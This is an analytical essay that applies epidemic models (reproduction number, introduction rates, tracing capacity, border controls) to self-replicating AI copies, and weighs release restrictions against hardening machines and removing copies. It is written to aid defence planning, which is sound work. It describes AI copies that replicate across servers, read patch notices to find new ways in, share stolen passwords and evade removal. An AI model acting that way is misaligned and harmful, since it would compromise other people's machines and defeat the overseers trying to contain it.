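Cutting transmission by 25 per cent and travel by 40 per cent led to fewer exported cases than a 90 per cent cut in travel alone. R was still about 1.9 after the 25 per cent cut in transmission, so reducing transmission can be valuable even when R stays far above 1. When transmission fell by half, which brings R to about 1.3, daily importations stayed in single figures whether travel was cut by 40 or 90 per cent.

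Chinazzi and colleagues describe the combined effect of the measures as synergistic, but in these four results the effects come close to simply multiplying. The tighter travel limit divides importations by about five, lower transmission divides them by about six and a half, and the two together divide them by 34. Each measure still reduces importations when the other is in place. Lowering λ and lowering the chance of a large cascade work the same way in the formula for N.

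The model estimated that, even with strong measures, about 100 infected travellers had already left mainland China by 1 February. With an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, the earlier estimate for COVID-19, about one introduction in seven would start a lasting epidemic. The chance that none of 100 introductions would start one is less than one in a million.

Data from the outbreak itself fit this account. *The effect of human mobility and control measures on the COVID-19 epidemic* compared cases in Chinese cities with records of travel from Wuhan. Early on, travel explained where cases appeared. After controls began, that relationship weakened, and new cases started to fall in most places. The authorities introduced many controls at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

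### When imported cases matter most

Importations matter more where there is little local spread or where R is close to 1. In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, Russell and colleagues (2021) estimated what share of each country's new infections would come from abroad without travel restrictions. Using estimates of 2020's reduced travel, they found that the share in May 2020 was above 10 per cent in 74 of 136 countries. By September, when many countries had more local cases, it was 10 per cent or less in 125 of 162 countries and below 1 per cent in 44. Half of those 44 were also far from the tipping point between decline and exponential growth, so they had the least to gain from restricting travel.

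When R is just below 1, each imported case starts a long chain of infections on average, so preventing one importation prevents many cases. Border controls are therefore more valuable at this point, but not necessarily better than reducing transmission, because the effect of reducing transmission on total cases also rises steeply as R approaches 1.

*Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) simulates two linked populations. With an R of 1.5 in the country exporting the disease, even a late halt to all travel prevented a large fraction of cases in the other country if its own R was at most 1. When its R was above 1, the benefit fell rapidly towards zero unless the halt began within the first few weeks. Similarly, if a government discovers an AI cascade late, closing a leak at a developer is still useful if copies reproduce slowly, but it can't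 stop a population that is already growing.

Extreme travel restrictions can delay an epidemic longer if R is only slightly above 1. In one Hong Kong study that Mateus and colleagues reviewed, a 99 per cent cut in air, land and sea travel delayed the peak of an influenza epidemic by up to a year at R = 1.1, but by no more than eight weeks at R = 1.7.

New Zealand and Australia came closest to eliminating introductions of COVID-19. They closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and later made arriving travellers spend two weeks in supervised quarantine, usually in hotels. *Minimising the use of costly control measures in an epidemic elimination strategy* (Plank, 2022) describes their approach, and Taiwan's, as strict border controls combined with a rapid response to each case that got through.

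Border controls and outbreak response were both necessary. Suppose one infected traveller a month got past a country's quarantine, and one in seven of them would start a lasting epidemic if nobody responded. The country would face an epidemic about every seven months. If it ended nine in ten of these while they were small, which depends on its capacity to trace contacts, the average time between epidemics would rise to about six years. The border controls also helped the response by keeping the number of outbreaks low enough to deal with individually.

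The border controls became less useful once the virus was spreading locally. New Zealand began moving away from elimination in late 2021, after failing to end an outbreak of the Delta variant. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* simulated the next phase and found that border cases had little effect on how long strict domestic controls would be needed, because there were few of them compared with local cases. Border cases mattered when the simulation started with no local cases, or when the government would tolerate only very few.

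### Where AI copies differ

The relationships between importations, R and delay apply to AI better than the specific numbers do. Software makers can respond faster than vaccine makers. Bajardi and colleagues point out that two weeks is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. It can be long enough to write a patch and send it to millions of machines, or to block an address from which copies download their weights. A delay that was nearly useless against influenza could therefore help against AI copies, though slow patching by many owners would use up much of it.

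AI copies can also adapt on purpose, whereas a virus changes through random mutation and the variants that spread best become more common. A copy could read the security notice that describes a patch, choose another way in and leave instructions for its successors. The halving of R after ten MERS cases is an optimistic guide to how well a response to AI copies would work, because the virus couldn't study the hospital's response. People can adapt to restrictions too. Someone who wants to launch an AI worm and can't get one model will look for another, whereas a traveller rarely intends to start an epidemic.

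Distance and national borders offer little protection, because a copy can attack a server on another continent as easily as one in the same building. A government that strictly controls its own developers is still exposed to copies launched elsewhere. An organisation can imitate New Zealand's border on a small scale by disconnecting its most important computers from the internet, but for the world as a whole, limits on introductions have to apply where models are trained, stored and released.

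Removing a copy also doesn't protect the machine it ran on. People who recover from measles are normally immune for life, so an epidemic leaves fewer people to infect as it spreads. In a simple model with an R of 1.5 and lasting immunity, about 58 per cent of people catch the disease and the epidemic then ends. Without immunity, infections settle at a steady level, with a third of the population infected at any time. The second model fits a server whose owner deletes the copy but leaves the flaw open, as it fit the devices that Mirai infected repeatedly. Repairing the flaw makes the machine immune to that attack and, like vaccination, can be done before any copy arrives.

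Investigators would also find it harder to tell introductions from local spread. PAHO can follow a measles lineage because the virus's genes differ slightly from one chain of transmission to another. All copies of a downloaded open-weight model can have identical weights, so investigators could not tell from the weights whether one copy had made the other or two people had launched them separately.

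## Dividing effort between the two strategies

The budget should go to reproduction limits as long as a 1 per cent cut in R costs less than its leverage times the cost of a 1 per cent cut in λ. Leverage is high near the critical point, so the money will often go to reproduction limits. Introduction limits should get more than this rule gives them if R may be well above 1, if responders are close to capacity, or if defenders need a few more months to harden their machines. Anthropic gave defenders some extra months in 2026 by restricting its strongest model, and they used that time to find far more flaws than they fixed.

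### A procedure

1. Choose n and the highest tolerable N. Someone who could accept one cascade of 1,000 copies every 20 years would set N at 0.05.
2. Write down a low and a high value for λ and for R. On present evidence, the range for R has to include values above 1.
3. Estimate what share of introductions the available restrictions can reach. In the earlier invented breakdown, private models and their users accounted for 40 per cent.
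4. Price a 1 per cent cut in λ and a 1 per cent cut in R.
5. Buy whichever lowers N more cheaply, then recalculate, because the prices and the leverage both change.

By the definition of leverage, reproduction limits are the better purchase while

cost of a 1 per cent cut in R < leverage of R × cost of a 1 per cent cut in λ.

Suppose a 1 per cent cut in introductions costs $100,000 and a 1 per cent cut in R costs $4 million. At R = 0.95 with Poisson offspring, the leverage is 72, so the cut in R is worth paying up to $7.2 million for. If copying is as uneven as k = 0.1, the leverage is 15 and the cut in R is worth only $1.5 million, so the money should go to limiting introductions. An analyst who knows both costs exactly can still choose the wrong strategy if they don't know k.

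Sometimes the third step settles how to divide effort before any costs are estimated. With 20 introductions a year and R = 1, N is 0.5, ten times the example's tolerable level of 0.05. Reaching that level takes either a 90 per cent cut in introductions or a cut of about 4 per cent in R. If restrictions can affect only 40 per cent of introductions, they can't reach it alone, however much is spent on them.

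The rule compares small steps, which can mislead when R is well above 1. At R = 1.5 the leverage is only 1.7, so if a 1 per cent cut in R costs five times as much as a 1 per cent cut in λ, limiting introductions achieves more for the money at each step. But 41 successive 1 per cent cuts bring R down to about 0.99 and lower N by 97 per cent, while the same money spent on λ lowers N by 87 per cent. The early cuts in R achieve little alone but make the later ones possible. Above the critical point, a planner should compare whole programmes, including one large enough to bring R below 1.

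Below the critical point, each further cut in R has a larger effect than the last, so introduction limits would become the better use of money again only if the cost of each cut rose even faster. N will often reach the tolerable level before that happens, and spending can stop there.

### Three worked cases

In the first case, λ is 10,000 introductions a year and R is 0.95, so N is about 15. Lowering R to 0.94 reduces N to about 7. To get the same reduction by limiting introductions, a policymaker would have to prevent 55 per cent of them, or 5,500 a year. A restriction that applied to 40 per cent of introductions and prevented all of those would reduce N to 9. Combining this restriction with the lower R would reduce N to 4.

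The second case has ten introductions a year and R = 1.1. The mean wait for a take-off is about 0.6 years, and a 90 per cent cut in λ lengthens it to about 6 years. If defenders need two years to bring R below 1, that cut lowers the chance of a take-off in the meantime from 97 to 30 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in R, to 0.99, would reduce the number of large cascades by about as much as the 90 per cent cut in λ. It would also ensure that every cascade eventually ends, which the cut in λ can't do. Limits on introductions are therefore worth having in this case mainly because they work sooner.

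In the third case, R is unknown and may exceed 1. The table compares halving λ with cutting R by 5 per cent, for Poisson offspring and n = 1,000. The pairing is arbitrary, but it shows how differently their effects depend on the true value of R.

| True R | Fall in N from halving λ | Fall in N from cutting R by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | over 99% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 94% |
| 1.10 | 50% | 51% |
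| 2.00 | 50% | 4% |

Halving λ reduces N by the same proportion in every row. The cut in R nearly solves the problem in the first row, where it was already small, but barely helps in the last, where it is largest. High values of R contribute most to the average of N, as the earlier example with two values showed. A planner who can't rule out an R of 2 should therefore put some money into introduction limits, even if the best guess for R is well below 1. Part of the budget could also go toward measuring R, because the result could change the whole allocation.

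### When responders run out of time

All three cases treat λ and R as independent, but they are not independent when the people who remove copies have more work than they can do.

*Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* (Malmberg and Britton, 2020) analyses this problem for a country trying to keep an epidemic out. Like the formula for N, its model has an arrival rate λ and a chance that each arrival starts an outbreak. In the paper's simulations, 100 teams trace infected arrivals and take an average of two days for each. An arrival has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic if a team is free and a 1 in 10 chance if every team is busy.

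For 80, 40 and 20 arrivals a day, the standard queueing formula for how often all the teams are busy gives mean waits for an epidemic of about eight hours, two months and 14 years. Halving arrivals from 80 to 40 a day multiplies the wait by nearly 200, whereas in the earlier formulas halving arrivals only doubles it. The leverage of λ, the arrival rate, is exactly 1 only while responders have time for every case.

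The large gain also depends on the teams working well. If each traced arrival had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic, 20 arrivals a day would start one after only 50 days on average. The large gain disappears with unlimited teams too. Malmberg and Britton find that cutting arrivals then either delays the epidemic in proportion or prevents one that was already very unlikely. Introduction limits are most valuable when the teams are effective and close to capacity.

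For AI copies, the load on responders depends heavily on λ. In the running example at R = 0.95, they would have to remove about 200,000 copies a year, or 550 a day. If they could remove 600 a day, a 10 per cent rise in introductions would be enough to create a backlog. If removal normally takes ten days, an average delay of about half a day would raise R from 0.95 to 1, which would produce more copies and lengthen the backlog. With 20 introductions a year, responders would have to remove only about one copy a day, and only a burst of launches would overwhelm them.

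Such a failure can be sudden. In the simulations in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and contact tracing suppressed a disease with a basic reproduction number of 2.3. At 2.7, they held the effective number just above 1, so cases grew until they used up the available tests. The share of the population eventually infected jumped from almost nothing to about half. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* examines a short influx of 4,000 hidden infections, most of which arrive within a week, as when holidaymakers come home. It concludes that tracing with fixed capacity needs a safety margin.

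How much overload matters depends on the model, though. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities* found only a moderate acceleration in its main example, but described the effect as "far from negligible". Once a cascade is growing, hiring more responders delays overload less than proportionally. In a simulation in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, a tracing service able to watch 800 people reached its limit after 14 days on average, and one ten times larger reached its limit after about 23 days.

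*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* summarises a model by Hellewell and colleagues (2020) in which simulated outbreaks began with 5, 20 or 40 cases, and the chance of controlling them fell as that number rose. Independent chains of transmission would produce this pattern even if tracing were never overloaded. If each chain has a 95 per cent chance of ending, all 5 end 77 per cent of the time and all 40 end only 13 per cent of the time. The review lists no limit on tracing capacity among the model's inputs. The review also warns that many cases can overwhelm a tracing system, but that is a separate effect, and the capacity models above are better evidence for it.

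### Cooperation and shared flaws

The calculation of P(T ≥ n) assumes that copies do not affect one another. The worm built by Guan and colleagues already violates this assumption, because its weaker machines depend on others to run the model. Copies could also share stolen passwords or lists of suitable servers. R would then rise with the number of copies running, so a large population might grow even where a small one would die out.

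In that case, introductions that arrive together are much more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. Suppose R is 0.90 until 50 copies are running at once, when they can pool enough information to push it above 1. With Poisson offspring, the chance of getting from m copies to 50 is roughly

(x^m − 1) / (x^50 − 1),

where x = 1.23 is the solution above 1 of x = e^(0.9(x−1)). Twenty copies launched together are about 270 times as likely to reach 50 as a single copy is. If they had started months apart, they would together have had only about 20 times the chance. Preventing one leaked file from causing a rush of launches could therefore matter more than a larger reduction in the yearly total.

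Cascades can also be correlated because they rely on the same flaw. Suppose all 20 introductions in a year rely on one flaw. R is 1.1 while the flaw is open, and owners have an even chance of fixing it before the year begins, which would take R close to zero. N, the expected number of large cascades a year, is then 1.8. N would be the same if each introduction relied on a different flaw with the same odds, but the chance of at least one large cascade would be 83 per cent instead of 48 per cent. If the shared flaw is still open when the year begins, the expected number of large cascades that year is 3.5.

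One patch would stop all of those cascades, which is a good reason to keep some money and staff in reserve for an emergency, even if the rule favours spending everything in advance. The reserve is worth less against an adaptive worm.

### What defenders did with early access

Restricting a model delays the introductions it would have caused. In the second worked case, a 90 per cent cut in λ that lasts six months lowers the chance of a take-off during those months from 59 to 8 per cent. If R is still 1.1 when the restriction ends, the next take-off is again about seven months away on average. If defenders have used the time to bring R down to 0.99, no later cascade can grow forever.

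The time before open-weight models catch up with private ones is short and may be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like private models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind the private frontier. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

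Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

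The results were much weaker for the open-source software that other programs rely on, much of which is maintained by volunteers. By then, these maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

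The backlog of unfixed flaws grew. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629. That is 12 per cent of those reported, against 14 per cent in May, though the May figure covered only serious flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, and only 15 were marked as fixed in the same period. Maintainers have had less time to fix recently reported flaws, so the low percentage partly reflects the speed of reporting. Even so, the programme was reporting flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

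Some of that work was also worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six others as low-severity ones. Every false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, so a programme meant to lower R can add to responder overload.

Nobody has measured how any of this affected R. A fix lowers R only when owners install it, and Anthropic counts the fixes maintainers release, not installations. Most flaws also never matter to an attacker. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Installing patches for those 200 flaws on neglected machines would probably lower R more than writing thousands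 of new patches.

The software industry appears to have sped up. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with about 100 in a typical month of 2025. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. The same surge in flaws led the US standards agency NIST to stop adding detailed analysis to every catalogued flaw and concentrate on the most dangerous. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, began letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers had finished checking them.

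Attackers have sped up too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. A patch protects the machines that receive it, but attackers can study it to learn how to enter the rest. If they can build an attack within hours while neglected machines go unpatched for months, publishing more patches could raise R for a while.

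Hardening may also become less effective as models improve. AISI built a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits on this result: the network had no human responders, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was switched off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. The faster model still needed a median of 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice it. A planner with a few months to prepare should therefore spend some of the money on monitoring and removal as well as on patches.

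### The argument for wider release

If defenders need strong models, restricting those models slows the defence. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had reached only 200 organisations.

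The best evidence for wider release comes from a model that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic reports that business customers used its public Opus 4.7 model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it launched a security tool for them. That is 28 times the 75 serious open-source fixes Anthropic had counted by then. The comparison favours the public model, because the customers were repairing their own code and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were. But it suggests that a weaker model used by people who can change the code may do more for defence than a stronger one whose findings go to overworked volunteers.

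Cheap open-weight models strengthen the argument, although attackers pay the same low prices for them. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its test networks cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

Whether wider release would lower N depends on R. If it doubled introductions at R = 0.95, defenders would have to lower R by just under 1 per cent to keep N unchanged. At R = 1.5 they would have to lower it by 21 per cent, to about 1.18. So the case for wider release is strong near or below the critical point but weak well above it. The case is weaker still because a release raises λ at once, while hardening takes months.

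On the 2026 evidence, a developer should widen access to its hosted models first for organisations that maintain their own code and can install their own fixes. Giving many more people a tool for finding flaws in other people's software would reduce R less while maintainers remain the bottleneck in fixing those flaws.

### When to change the allocation

Longer chains suggest that R is rising. At R = 0.8 with Poisson offspring, about one introduction in 27 leads to a chain that continues for ten generations after the first copy. At R = 1, about one in six does. Five such chains among 30 introductions would strongly justify raising an estimate of 0.8. If R is still near 1, more money should go to reproduction limits. If it is far above 1, introduction limits should tighten immediately while defenders prepare a programme large enough to bring R back down.

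Removal times are worth watching alongside the chains. If copies are surviving longer and responders' backlog is growing, even a temporary restriction on introductions could prevent overload. This is one of the few situations in which a short pause could have a large effect.

If the share of copies without a known source rises, more copies could be coming from new introductions of open-weight models, in which case restrictions on private models affect a smaller share of λ. The copies could also be descendants of known copies whose links investigators have missed, in which case R is higher than estimated from the records. Near the critical point, either explanation is a reason to move money from release restrictions to reproduction limits. Some of that money should pay for better tracing, to distinguish new introductions from descendants of known copies.

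A restriction also becomes less valuable as open models gain the ability it restricts, and published tests differ on how close they are. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest private models on cyber tasks. In November, two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five commercial ones at finding planted flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. In July, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

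Tests of whole attacks are more relevant to replication. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in the testing company Vals' simulated corporate networks, compared with 81 per cent for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. Neither figure measures self-replication. The clearest sign that effort should shift towards reducing reproduction would be an open-weight model that could break into a monitored network, install itself and direct the next copy without help from a stronger model. Keeping a private model with the same ability off the market would then prevent few introductions, and the money and staff time spent on the restriction would do more good if used to remove copies and repair neglected machines.
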